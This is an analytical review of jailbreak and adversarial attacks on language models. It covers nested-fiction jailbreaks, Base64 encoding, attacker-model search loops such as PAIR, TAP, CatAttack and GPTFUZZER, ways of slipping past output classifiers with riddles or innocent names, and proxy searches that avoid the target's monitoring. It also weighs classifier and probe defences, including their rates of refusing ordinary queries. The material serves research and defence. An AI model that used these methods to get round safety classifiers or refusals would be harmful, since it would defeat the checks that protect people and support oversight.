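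A nested story reaches the refused content in stages, much as Milgram's volunteers increased the voltage in small steps. Five layers of fiction generally worked better than one, though with too many, the model's replies could drift from the request. Follow-up questions also helped. In one test, GPT-4's score rose from 24% after the first reply to 53% after three more questions.

The comparison with Milgram's experiment explains much less about why the model complies. Milgram's volunteers knew what the experimenter wanted and obeyed despite their distress, whereas DeepInception disguises the request. The person asking for a story also has no special authority. Li and colleagues didn't test the same story with and without an authority figure, so their results can't show that authority matters. The hint experiments give some reason to doubt that it does, since hints kept their effect even after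 the prompt had called their source unreliable.

Li and colleagues write that the model enters a state of "self-loss", but they measured only its output. They also offer a more modest explanation, that nested instructions hide the purpose of a request and direct the model towards the surface task. This explanation does not require the model to have a sense of responsibility.

### Competing objectives and gaps in training

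*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers a different explanation, based on how developers train models. (This group is separate from the two cited earlier as Wei and colleagues.) The paper proposes two ways safety training can fail.

Misleading framing can exploit competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but also to continue text plausibly and follow instructions. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the model's training to do the other two. Generalization is mismatched because a model learns its abilities from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it may understand an unusual request without recognising it as one to refuse.

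Wei and colleagues tested both ideas with 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with eight when they told it to avoid the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when they reversed those instructions. The two prompts were about equally unusual, so the difference probably came from what the instructions said, as competing objectives would predict.

To test mismatched generalization, they encoded the requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered about a third of these. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them, so GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack.

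Both ideas could explain DeepInception. The model has learned to follow ordinary instructions such as writing a story, and safety training probably includes few examples of stories inside stories. The product of probabilities is compatible with either explanation, because it describes how the model reaches the answer but doesn't explain why training failed to block it.

### Telling the explanations apart

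One experiment would be to train two copies of an open model, the first to refuse harmful requests asked plainly, and the second to also refuse them inside stories while still writing innocent stories. If gaps in training are the main problem, the second copy should refuse harmful stories and remain good at innocent ones. If the objectives compete, harmful requests inside stories should still sometimes succeed, or the second copy should refuse more innocent stories.

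A further test could put the same intermediate text into the prompt instead of having the model write it. If the model complied just as often, the compliance would come from the text itself, and drawing the model in gradually would matter less. Adding and removing an authority figure would test the comparison with Milgram.

The evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they couldn't examine how the companies had trained their models. Claude v1.3 seems to have been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests, which supports the explanation that attacks exploit gaps in training. Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same role play, so it may have learned to reject the format rather than the harm.

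*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines attack techniques that a model could resist separately and reports support for mismatched generalization. Combining techniques makes a prompt less familiar, but it also adds instructions that compete with refusal, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the causes as not yet sufficiently understood.

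### Training and prompting against disguised requests

If gaps in training are the cause, the obvious remedy is to include disguised requests in safety training. Anthropic's figures suggest that safety training in early 2025 was far from enough. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on thousands of attempts to get information about chemical weapons, many disguised by rewording, translation or codes. With safety training alone, the model blocked 14% of the attempts.

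Training against false premises has also had limited success. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 examples, most of them showing how to handle a false statement, but the share of false theorems it "proved" fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. Telling a model to check the statement before attempting a proof worked better, cutting that share to 43.7% for Qwen3-4B and by about 34 points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

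The In-Context Defence from the previous section, which puts example refusals in the prompt, had mixed results against DeepInception. It lowered the harmfulness scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o to about 20%, but left Vicuna's unchanged and slightly raised GPT-3.5's. It also led models to refuse ordinary requests for stories.

### Classifiers that check inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate program that checks text and can block it. It doesn't have to write a story or play a role, so instructions to do so interfere less with its task. An input classifier reads the request, while an output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can catch harmful content that wasn't apparent in the request.

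Sharma and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The classifiers raised the share of attempts blocked on the chemical-weapons tests from 14% to 95%. They also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The same paper reports that people spent over 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype of a classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and the later, practical version had undergone only automated tests.

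People later broke a system of that design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four jailbreaks that each drew answers to all eight test questions, at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Some attackers used framing, asking for replies in riddles or with innocent names for chemicals. An output classifier that couldn't see the request couldn't tell what such a reply was about.

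Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request. This took more compute, so the next version used a small classifier to check everything and a larger one to check only what the small one flagged. The latest version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary queries refused |
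|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found eight in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. The individual counts are too small to show which of the three is safest. Experts outside the main test found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

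The latest system refuses about one ordinary query in 2,000. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how companies screen traffic, cites an Anthropic estimate that the system adds roughly 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The probe also partly answers an objection from Wei and colleagues, because it can use whatever the model has computed about a request. They argued that a safeguard must be as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a weaker filter can't recognise a disguised request that only the stronger model can interpret.

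Disguised requests also tend to produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could handle most requests and pass the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The probes check only the input, so they could miss a harmless-looking story request that leads to a harmful reply. The researchers also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers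 who adapt to them.

According to *Exstill*, OpenAI similarly uses small classifiers to decide which traffic a slower reasoning model should examine. In all such systems, a disguised prompt that gets past the first check never reaches the stronger one. The first check's misses therefore matter more than its false alarms, which only lead to a second check.

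## What does an attacker gain by using another language model?

People wrote most of the misleading framings in the previous section by hand. An attacker model can write them instead, which makes attacks cheaper to run and can reduce the number of calls they need. It is less clear that using one makes attacks more successful.

### A model that suggests words

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill gaps in text from the words on both sides. Developers adapted it to tasks such as sorting reviews by training it further on labelled examples. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used the original BERT to attack these adapted versions. (They are not the group behind DeepInception.)

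Like advICL, the attack first ranks the words in a text $S$ by how far the logit of the correct label, $o_y$, falls without them. It puts a blank in place of each word instead of deleting it:

$$I_i = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus i})$$

The attacker starts with the word that has the largest $I_i$ and uses the original BERT to suggest other words that would fit in its place. BERT reads the sentence with the word still there, because if it were given only "I like the ___" instead of "I like the cat", it might suggest "dog", which fits but means something else. The attacker then tries the suggestions on the target greedily, as in advICL.

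BERT also suggests antonyms, which would change the correct label, so Li, Ma and colleagues filter them out for sentiment tasks.

They compared their attack with TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). TextFooler also replaces words one by one, but it picks substitutes by their general similarity to the original word, without using the surrounding sentence. The comparison therefore gives a fair idea of what the language model adds. In each pair below, TextFooler comes first.

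| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% / 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 6.6% / 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% / 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% / 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |

BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest substitutes, lowered accuracy by only two to four points more than TextFooler, partly because TextFooler had already left accuracy so low. On one language-inference test, TextFooler lowered it more. The clearer gain is that BERT-Attack made 40% to 65% fewer calls to the target model. The average film review has 215 words, so BERT-Attack uses about 215 of its 454 calls to rank the words and the other 240 or so to try substitutes. If TextFooler uses as many calls for ranking,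 it needs about 920 to try substitutes. BERT-Attack needs fewer because its suggestions are better and fail less often.

Both attacks need logits, so neither would run as published against an API that returns only text.

### A target that rewrites its own test

*An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for scores by having the target model write the attack. The attacker gives the model a sentence with its correct label and asks it to rewrite the sentence so that the meaning stays the same but the model itself would label it wrongly. The attacker then sends the new sentence back as an ordinary question.

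Each request allowed one of nine kinds of edit. Some were tiny, such as typos in at most two words or a couple of stray characters at the end. Others replaced words with synonyms, paraphrased the sentence, or added a meaningless social-media handle. A filter discarded rewrites that scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity. It also discarded character and word edits that changed more than 15% of the words.

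Across six language tests, the attack succeeded on 42.5% of the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, and on 48.3% when the request included five examples of the edit. An older collection of adversarial sentences, built against BERT-type models, had a success rate of 25.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the examples lowered the success rate from 50.8% to 40.1%. That model tended to copy the arrow that separated the two halves of each example, and the filter then rejected the sentence.

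In these rates, an attack counts as a success if any of the nine edits works. No single kind of edit had an average success rate above 17% on GPT-3.5. If the edits worked independently at their reported rates, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time, so the edits must often have worked on the same sentences.

The request also contains a conflict, because the easiest way to get the opposite label is to write a sentence for which that label is correct. Adding examples raised the success rate of paraphrased film reviews from 10% to 39%, and of reviews with a new sentence structure from 18% to 49%, but hardly changed either rate on the other five tests. Some of those reviews may actually have changed from positive to negative, which an automatic similarity measure can miss.

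This also affects the evidence on transfer. Sentences built with GPT-3.5 succeeded 48% of the time on GPT-3.5 itself, but 65% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 74% on Llama-2-13B. The attack may transfer well to weaker models, but a review whose sentiment had really changed would also count as a success against every model. At least part of the weakness is real, because adding a meaningless handle to the end of a review can't change its sentiment, yet it changed GPT-3.5's label on about a quarter of the film reviews.

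### Proposer, target and judge

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loop called PAIR. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker model then uses all three to write a new prompt, whereas the model in the self-attack doesn't learn from a failed rewrite. The loop ends when the judge records a success or the query budget runs out.

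The judge's score guides the search, as the logit does in BERT-Attack, but the attacker model also receives the target's reply, which can show why a prompt failed. However, if the judge scores a reply wrongly, the search can stop at a prompt that did not work or continue in the wrong direction.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the PAIR work, reports that PAIR uses twenty queries, which it calls a more than 250-fold improvement over earlier attacks such as GCG. That would put GCG at about 5,000 queries or more. The queries aren't equivalent, though, because only GCG needs the model's weights.

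PAIR worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Gemini Pro, but Chao and colleagues say it struggled against Llama-2 and the first two generations of Claude. They suggest that attacking those models may take more manual work, such as changing the attacker model's instructions.

A harmless example, with invented replies and scores, shows how the feedback helps. Cinema tickets cost $8, and Nadia buys three with a $50 note. The target has to work out her change, which is $26. The attacker model may add one sentence to the problem, as long as the right answer stays the same. The judge gives a wrong answer 10 and other replies less, with higher scores for those that seem closer to a wrong answer.

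| Round | Added sentence | Target's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cinema has 120 seats. | $26, with no mention of the seats | 1 |
| 2 | Popcorn costs $6. | $26, after checking whether Nadia bought any | 4 |
| 3 | Last week she also bought popcorn for $6. | $20 | 10 |

The target's working in the second reply includes the price of popcorn, so the attacker model develops that idea in the third round. If the target had returned only the number, the first two replies would have been identical and the attacker model would have had no evidence of which sentence was more promising. The loop therefore works better on targets that explain their answers than on a labeller that returns one word.

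Suppose the third sentence had been "She also buys popcorn for $6." The right answer would then be $20, but a judge that compared the reply with the stored answer of $26 would still record a success. The loop also needs to check that the added text hasn't changed the problem.

### One path or many

The example used nine calls, three each to the attacker model, the target and the judge. The company that runs the target saw only the three calls to the target.

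Each PAIR search revises one prompt at a time, though an attacker can run several searches in parallel. If an early revision is a poor one, later revisions tend to repeat its mistake. A branching search, such as the one used in the attack TAP, keeps several prompts at once. The attacker model writes a few revisions of each, a judge discards those that have drifted from the task, and the target answers the rest. The highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

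Suppose the search keeps three prompts and writes four revisions of each per round, and the judge discards half of the revisions. Each round then takes 12 calls to the attacker model and six to the target. Five rounds take 60 calls to the attacker model and 30 to the target, plus 60 checks for drift and 30 scores from the judge. The target's operator can't see most of the extra work.

Hong and colleagues ran both attacks on six models behind APIs, with no added defence. TAP got harmful replies to 20.5% of requests and PAIR to 10.0%. But 8.3 calls per request were logged for TAP and only 1.0 for PAIR. Unless some calls weren't logged, PAIR rarely got past its first prompt in these tests. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't show that branching works better than a single path of twenty attempts.

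### CatAttack

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used the loop to find sentences that make models fail at mathematics. Their method, CatAttack, used GPT-4o as the attacker model, which could add text before or after a problem but not change the problem itself. A judge compared each reply with the known answer.

The intended target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that is slow and expensive to query. Rajeev and colleagues therefore ran the search on a proxy, the cheaper DeepSeek V3 from the same family, and tried the successful prompts on R1 afterwards:

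1. V3 correctly answered 1,618 of 2,000 problems without any added text.
2. In up to twenty rounds per problem, the loop found a prompt that V3 got wrong for 574 of them, or 35%.
3. Of those 574 prompts, 114 also led R1 to a wrong answer, or about 20%.
4. People checked the successful prompts. About 60% still had the original meaning, and R1 was really wrong on about 80% of those.

If the shares in the last step apply to all 114 prompts, about 55 of them are genuine successes, or 3% of the 1,618 problems. Two-fifths of the checked prompts had changed the problem, even though the attacker model had to review its own edits for this fault. The 35% success rate on V3 is probably too high for the same reason.

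Rajeev and colleagues then looked for sentences that would work on any problem. They chose three and added them to 225 problems. The table shows how many times more often each model answered wrongly on the edited problems than on the originals. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's outputs.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
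| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| A question about whether the answer might be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The paper's best-known result is that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. If the paper numbers the sentences in the same order throughout, these figures don't fit that result, and the sentence about cats seems to have made no difference on R1.

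R1's error rate rose threefold, from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the higher figure counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to an error. With no attack at all, a model that makes an error on 1.5% of single runs would make at least one error in three runs on about 4.4% of problems. Chance could therefore explain nearly all of the increase, unless the baseline also allowed for several tries, which is unclear from the paper. The results for single sentences are a better guide, and they average about 1.6 times R1's normal error rate.

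The sentence that worked best on R1 is a misleading hint rather than an irrelevant statement, so here an LLM-assisted search found an induced attack. In one geometry problem, R1 used 2,346 tokens without the hint and correctly gave the length of a triangle's side as 61. With the hint, it used 16,420 tokens, reached a contradiction and answered 175, with the explanation that the problem had suggested this value.

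Companies pay for the computing behind every token, so longer answers are a cost in themselves. With the added sentences, 28% of R1's answers and 26% of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than 1.5 times as long as the originals. Only 4.8% and 1.3%, respectively, were more than four times as long. The added sentences can't account for all of the increase, because answers to an unedited problem also vary in length from run to run. The paper doesn't report how much they vary.

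Researchers had found sentences like these before. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested a model that answers questions about tables by adding phrases with no real content to the questions. Four phrases made from words that the model relied on too heavily cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, counting an answer as wrong if any one of the phrases caused an error. Phrases made from other words cut it only to 27.1%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues built trigger phrases using a deliberately simple reading model and found that they also worked, to some degree, on more advanced models.

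Those studies used information from inside a model to choose the words. CatAttack's attacker model instead uses guesses and feedback, and it produces sentences that a person might write. An attacker can then add a finished sentence to any problem without running the search again.

### Does assistance raise the success rate?

Hong and colleagues tested 16 black-box attacks, ten of which used an assistant model. On the six models behind APIs, with defences in place, the unassisted attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time and the assisted ones 9.4%. On five smaller open models, the rates were 21.2% and 20.4%. The assisted attacks made 3.7 calls per request on the API models, while the unassisted ones made 1.0.

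The defended rates are averages over five defences, some of which nobody would deploy. One filter blocks almost any reply that doesn't look like a refusal, and three of the five defences cut the API models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by more than 60 percentage points, from 89%. The rates without defences are more informative, and they also show unassisted attacks succeeding more often. Averaging the published results for each attack gives 34% for the unassisted attacks on the API models and 22% for the assisted ones.

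The two groups contain different attacks, so this doesn't mean that adding an assistant makes an attack worse. In some of the assisted attacks, the model only translates a request or puts it into the past tense, without any search. The six assisted attacks that also use a judge averaged 12.3% against defended API models, while the four without a judge averaged 4.9%. On the open models, the averages were 25% and 13%. The benefit may therefore come more from checking results and trying again than from having a model write the prompt.

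Single methods also strongly affect the averages. The defended rates on the API models range from 2.4% to 20.5% for assisted attacks and from 3.7% to 29.8% for unassisted ones. Without CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code, the unassisted average falls from 14.6% to 11.5%.

The answer also depends on which attacks count as "assisted". GPTFUZZER, the strongest assisted attack, starts from human-written prompts, has a model vary them, and keeps the variants that work. Hong and colleagues count it as LLM-assisted. A second review, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), reserves the category for attacks carried out mostly by a model, and puts GPTFUZZER among template-based attacks.

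All ten assisted attacks used GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, and a different choice could have changed the results. Hong and colleagues tried four assistants in one attack on Qwen3-8B, in which the assistant writes a description of a role:

| Assistant | Requests it refused to help with | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 42% |
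| Qwen3-8B, attacking itself | 0% | 27% |

The best assistant was an old model with little safety training. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, but it did no better than GPT-4o-mini even on the requests that both agreed to help with. When Qwen3-8B was the target, it was also the least effective assistant, so Xu, Kong and colleagues' idea of using the target as its own attacker may be convenient but not the strongest choice.

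The assistants also succeeded on different requests. An attacker who tried all four assistants would have succeeded on 88% of the requests. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 44 and GPT-5.2 on 42, but only 18 requests were common to both.

### A low average and a strong best case

The average over 16 attacks can hide a serious weakness. These are Hong and colleagues' results for the API models without defences:

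| Target | Average of 16 attacks | Best attack | Did the best attack use an assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 41.8%, GPTFUZZER | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 36.0%, DRA | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.0% | 68.0%, CodeChameleon | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.9% | 94.0%, CodeChameleon | No |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 46.1% | 86.0%, CodeChameleon | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.2% | 91.0%, DRA | No |

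GPT-5.2 has by far the lowest average attack success rate, but Gemini 3 Flash has a lower worst case. GPTFUZZER succeeded against GPT-5.2 41.8% of the time, while the other 15 attacks averaged about 2% and most of the fixed disguises stayed near zero. The average describes an attacker who picks a published method at random, but an attacker who can try several and keep the best will do about as well as GPTFUZZER.

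Hong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's weakness lies near the boundary between requests it refuses and requests it answers, where a search can find a prompt that just gets through. That fits the low success rates for fixed disguises, since a developer can train a model to recognise a known disguise, while a search keeps producing new ones. But an assistant model was clearly not enough on its own, because the nine other assisted attacks, including PAIR and TAP, can have averaged at most about 4% on GPT-5.2. GPTFUZZER's starting stock of human-written prompts may have mattered as much as the model that varied them.

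GPTFUZZER was also the best of the 16 attacks on all five open models, so its success on GPT-5.2 wasn't a chance result of one test. OpenAI has since released several models, including the GPT-6 series, and these results don't show whether the same search would work on them.

### Defences against repeated search

Every search leaves a series of related queries, and each reply helps the attacker choose the next one. A defender can make the replies less informative, limit how many queries the attacker can send, or look for patterns in the queries.

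A developer can stop BERT-Attack and advICL from running as published by withholding probabilities, but PAIR, CatAttack and GPTFUZZER need only the text of the reply. The developer could also replace detailed refusals with one fixed sentence, which would give the attacker model less information to use. Ordinary users would no longer learn why the model refused.

Query limits work best against the searches that need the most calls. Under a limit of 100 calls an hour, BERT-Attack would take about four and a half hours on one film review, while PAIR could run its twenty-call search five times in an hour. GPTFUZZER averaged fewer than five calls per request in Hong and colleagues' tests. A limit low enough to stop PAIR and GPTFUZZER would also stop most developers from running an ordinary application. Attackers can also open more accounts to get around a limit.

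The third defence compares each query with others from the same account. BERT-Attack is easy to recognise in principle, because it sends hundreds of copies of one review that differ by a word. An attacker model rewrites the whole prompt, so the defender has to compare meanings instead of wording. False alarms are a problem with both kinds of comparison. A company that sorts reviews puts the same instructions and demonstrations before each one, so nearly all of its queries look alike. A developer who is improving a prompt also behaves much like an attacker.

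Counting an account's flagged prompts over time may work better than looking for similar text. Suppose a classifier catches only 20% of an attacker's prompts. Over twenty independent attempts, it will flag at least one about 99% of the time. Blocking that prompt achieves little, because the attacker model writes another, but recording the flag against the account could expose the search. A single flag isn't enough to justify action, though. If the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary query in 2,000, a customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 39% chance of at least one flag. The defender would need to set a threshold that depends on how many queries the account has sent.

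There is little evidence on how well such account-level defences work against language-model attackers. All nine defences that Hong and colleagues tested deal with one request at a time. Neither their classification of defences nor the one by Xu, Hu and colleagues has a category for linking an account's queries.

Searching on a proxy model avoids all three defences. CatAttack could make up to 32,360 attempts on DeepSeek V3, but then needed only 574 prompts on R1. DeepSeek has published V3's weights, so an attacker can run the whole search on private computers, where no company can monitor it. The target's operator would see only the finished prompts. The operator might still notice a sentence that works on any problem, because it would appear in many unrelated queries until the attacker has it reworded.

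Defences that judge single requests therefore remain necessary, and some are effective against a search. In Hong and colleagues' tests, each search ran against the defended model, so the attacker could respond to the defence's effects. PrimeGuard, a defence that assesses a request's intent and risk before deciding how to handle it, lowered GPTFUZZER's success rate on the open models from 85% to roughly 4%. It also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 4 points and scores on two instruction-following tests by 10 to 12 points. GPTFUZZER revises its prompts without knowing which defence is in place, so an attacker who designed a search around PrimeGuard might do better.

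### The same loop in red-teaming

Developers can run these searches on their own models before release, a practice called red-teaming. Chao and colleagues intended PAIR for this use. They propose collecting the prompts that succeed, both for safety training and for training a dedicated attacker model.

A developer has the advantage over an outside attacker of being able to query the model without limit, see its probabilities, and use an attacker model that doesn't refuse to help. The comparison of assistants suggests using more than one. With Vicuna-13B alone, a team testing Qwen3-8B would have found successful attacks for 61 of the 100 requests and missed 27 that the other three assistants found.

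People still need to check the results before training on them. In CatAttack, about 40% of the checked prompts changed the mathematical problem. A developer who paired those prompts with the original answers would train the model to get the changed problems wrong.

A search that finds no successful attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe. PAIR had little success against Llama-2 as published, but Chao and colleagues thought it might need different instructions or settings, so the failure may have been due to the search as much as the model. On GPT-5.2, a red team that relied on the typical attack in Hong and colleagues' collection would have seen a success rate of about 2% and missed the method that worked on two requests in five. Xu, Hu and colleagues add that many existing attacks reuse the same few patterns, so a developer who trains only on those attacks may end up with a model that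 recognises little beyond those patterns. To check, the developer has to run a new search on the retrained model, preferably with a different attacker model.

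## How does swapping table entries mislead a column labeller?

The entity swap is meant to leave a column's correct label unchanged. This makes it a stricter test than many of the edits described so far, which can change the correct answer as well as the model's. *Adversarial Attacks on Tables with Entity Swap* (Koleva, Ringsquandl and Tresp, 2023) introduced it as the first black-box attack on tables.

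Column type annotation is useful because large collections of tables often have missing or unhelpful column names. Other programs use the assigned types to search the collection, check the entries or join tables. If a column of universities loses its label, a search for university data may miss it.

### What the labeller has to do

Koleva and colleagues define a table as $T=(E,H)$, where $E$ contains the entries and $H$ the headers. The labeller $h$ takes a table and a column number $j$ and returns a set of types. It returns a set because types overlap: a column of tennis players is both "athlete" and "person". The attacker starts with a correctly labelled column and looks for an altered table $T'$ such that

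$$h(T,j)\cap h(T',j)=\varnothing$$

which means that none of the original labels survives. Every new entry must belong to the column's most specific type. If the labels are "person" and "athlete", the replacement has to be an athlete. A politician would keep "person" correct but not "athlete".

This condition keeps the column's label correct, but a swap can still make the table inaccurate. If the next column gives each athlete's sport, replacing Serena Williams with the footballer Neymar and leaving "tennis" beside his name makes the row false. Koleva and colleagues call the change imperceptible, which is true only for a reader who checks nothing beyond the kind of thing the column lists.

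They attacked TURL, a table model that Deng, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *TURL*, trained on about 570,000 Wikipedia tables. Deng and colleagues then trained it further on 628,254 labelled columns, using 255 types from Freebase, a public database of facts. TURL averages the numerical representations of a column's entries and computes a separate logit $o$ for each type. A standard formula turns each logit into a probability:

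$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-o}}$$

These probabilities needn't add up to 1, so TURL can give a column several labels or none.

### Which entries to swap

The attacker hides one entry at a time behind a marker that stands for a missing word, and records how far the logits of the correct types fall. The entry's importance score is the largest of those falls:

$$\text{score}(e_i)=\max_{c}\big[o_c(T,j)-o_c(T\setminus e_i,\,j)\big]$$

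Here $c$ runs over the column's correct types, and $T\setminus e_i$ is the table with entry $e_i$ hidden. The method follows BERT-Attack, which ranks the words of a review in much the same way.

Suppose a labeller processes a column listing Serena Williams, Lionel Messi, Usain Bolt and Simone Biles, and outputs logits of 6.0 for "person" and 2.0 for "athlete" (invented values). The probabilities are 0.998 and 0.88, so the labeller assigns both labels if it requires a probability above 0.5.

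| Hidden entry | "Person" logit | "Athlete" logit | Falls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serena Williams | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Lionel Messi | 5.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 and 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Usain Bolt | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Simone Biles | 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 |

Biles ranks above Bolt because hiding her name lowers the "person" logit by 0.9, even though Bolt matters more for "athlete". An attacker who swaps half the column would replace Messi and Williams.

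### Which entities to put in their place

An embedding model turns each chosen entry, and every available entity of the same type, into a list of numbers. The attacker takes the candidate with the lowest cosine similarity to the original:

$$e_i'=\arg\min_{e'\in A_c}\cos(e_i,e')$$

where $A_c$ is the set of candidates. (The formula that Koleva and colleagues printed in the workshop proceedings has a maximum instead, which would select the most similar candidate, but the text beside it says "most dissimilar".)

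Suppose each athlete is represented by just two numbers, with Messi at (0.6, 0.8) and Williams at (0.8, −0.6). There are three candidates:

| Candidate | Numbers | Similarity to Messi | Similarity to Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neymar | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Roger Federer | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Eliud Kipchoge | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 | 0.94 |

All these lists have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products. For Messi and Kipchoge it is 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 0.28, or 0.35. Kipchoge therefore replaces Messi, and Neymar replaces Williams. If the logits for the new column are 5.8 for "person" and −0.4 for "athlete", the probability of "athlete" is 0.40, so the labeller drops that label.

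The attacker has made six calls: one for the original column, four for the ranking and one to see the result. The entity swap keeps the number of calls low by picking a replacement without trying any on the target first, whereas BERT-Attack tries many substitutes before settling on one.

The published method does not prevent the attacker from using the same replacement more than once. If all four entries were footballers with similar representations, one athlete with a distant representation might replace all four. The least similar member of a type may also be unusual, such as a person who is better known for something else or whom the database has put under the wrong type. The altered columns may therefore be stranger than might be expected when each replacement has the same type as the original.

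### What the swaps did to TURL's labels

Koleva and colleagues drew replacements from two pools. One contained all the entities in the test tables, and the other, the filtered pool, left out any that also appeared in the training tables. Their main results use the filtered pool:

| Entries swapped | F1 | Precision | Recall | Labels given per 100 correct ones | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
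| None | 88.86 | 90.54 | 87.23 | 96 | 9 |
| 20% | 83.4 | 90.3 | 77.8 | 86 | 8 |
| 40% | 72.0 | 87.9 | 60.9 | 69 | 8 |
| 60% | 55.3 | 80.4 | 42.1 | 52 | 10 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 42 | 14 |
| All | 26.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 35 | 17 |

Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model gives. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. Swapping every entry lowered F1 by 62 points, or 70% of its original value.

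The last two columns, which follow from precision and recall, show that the attack mostly made TURL omit labels rather than give wrong ones. For every 100 labels it should have given, TURL gave 87 before the attack and 18 after it. Wrong labels rose only from 9 to 17, and didn't rise at all until more than 40% of the entries had changed. A search for columns of athletes would therefore miss many of them, but it would return relatively few columns of something else.

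TURL's design makes this possible because unfamiliar names can lower the logits of all types at once, leaving every probability below the threshold. A labeller that had to pick exactly one type would give a wrong label in such cases, so other systems may not show this pattern of precision and recall.

The first swaps lowered F1 the least, even though the attack begins with the most important entries. Swapping the first fifth of the entries lowered F1 by 5.5 points, the second fifth by a further 11.4 and the third by a further 16.7. Because TURL averages over the column, a majority of unchanged entries can usually keep the label from changing. The median test table has 12 rows, so a fifth is two or three names. Swapping that many reduced F1 by only 6%, though Koleva and colleagues conclude that even subtle modifications can change the predictions significantly.

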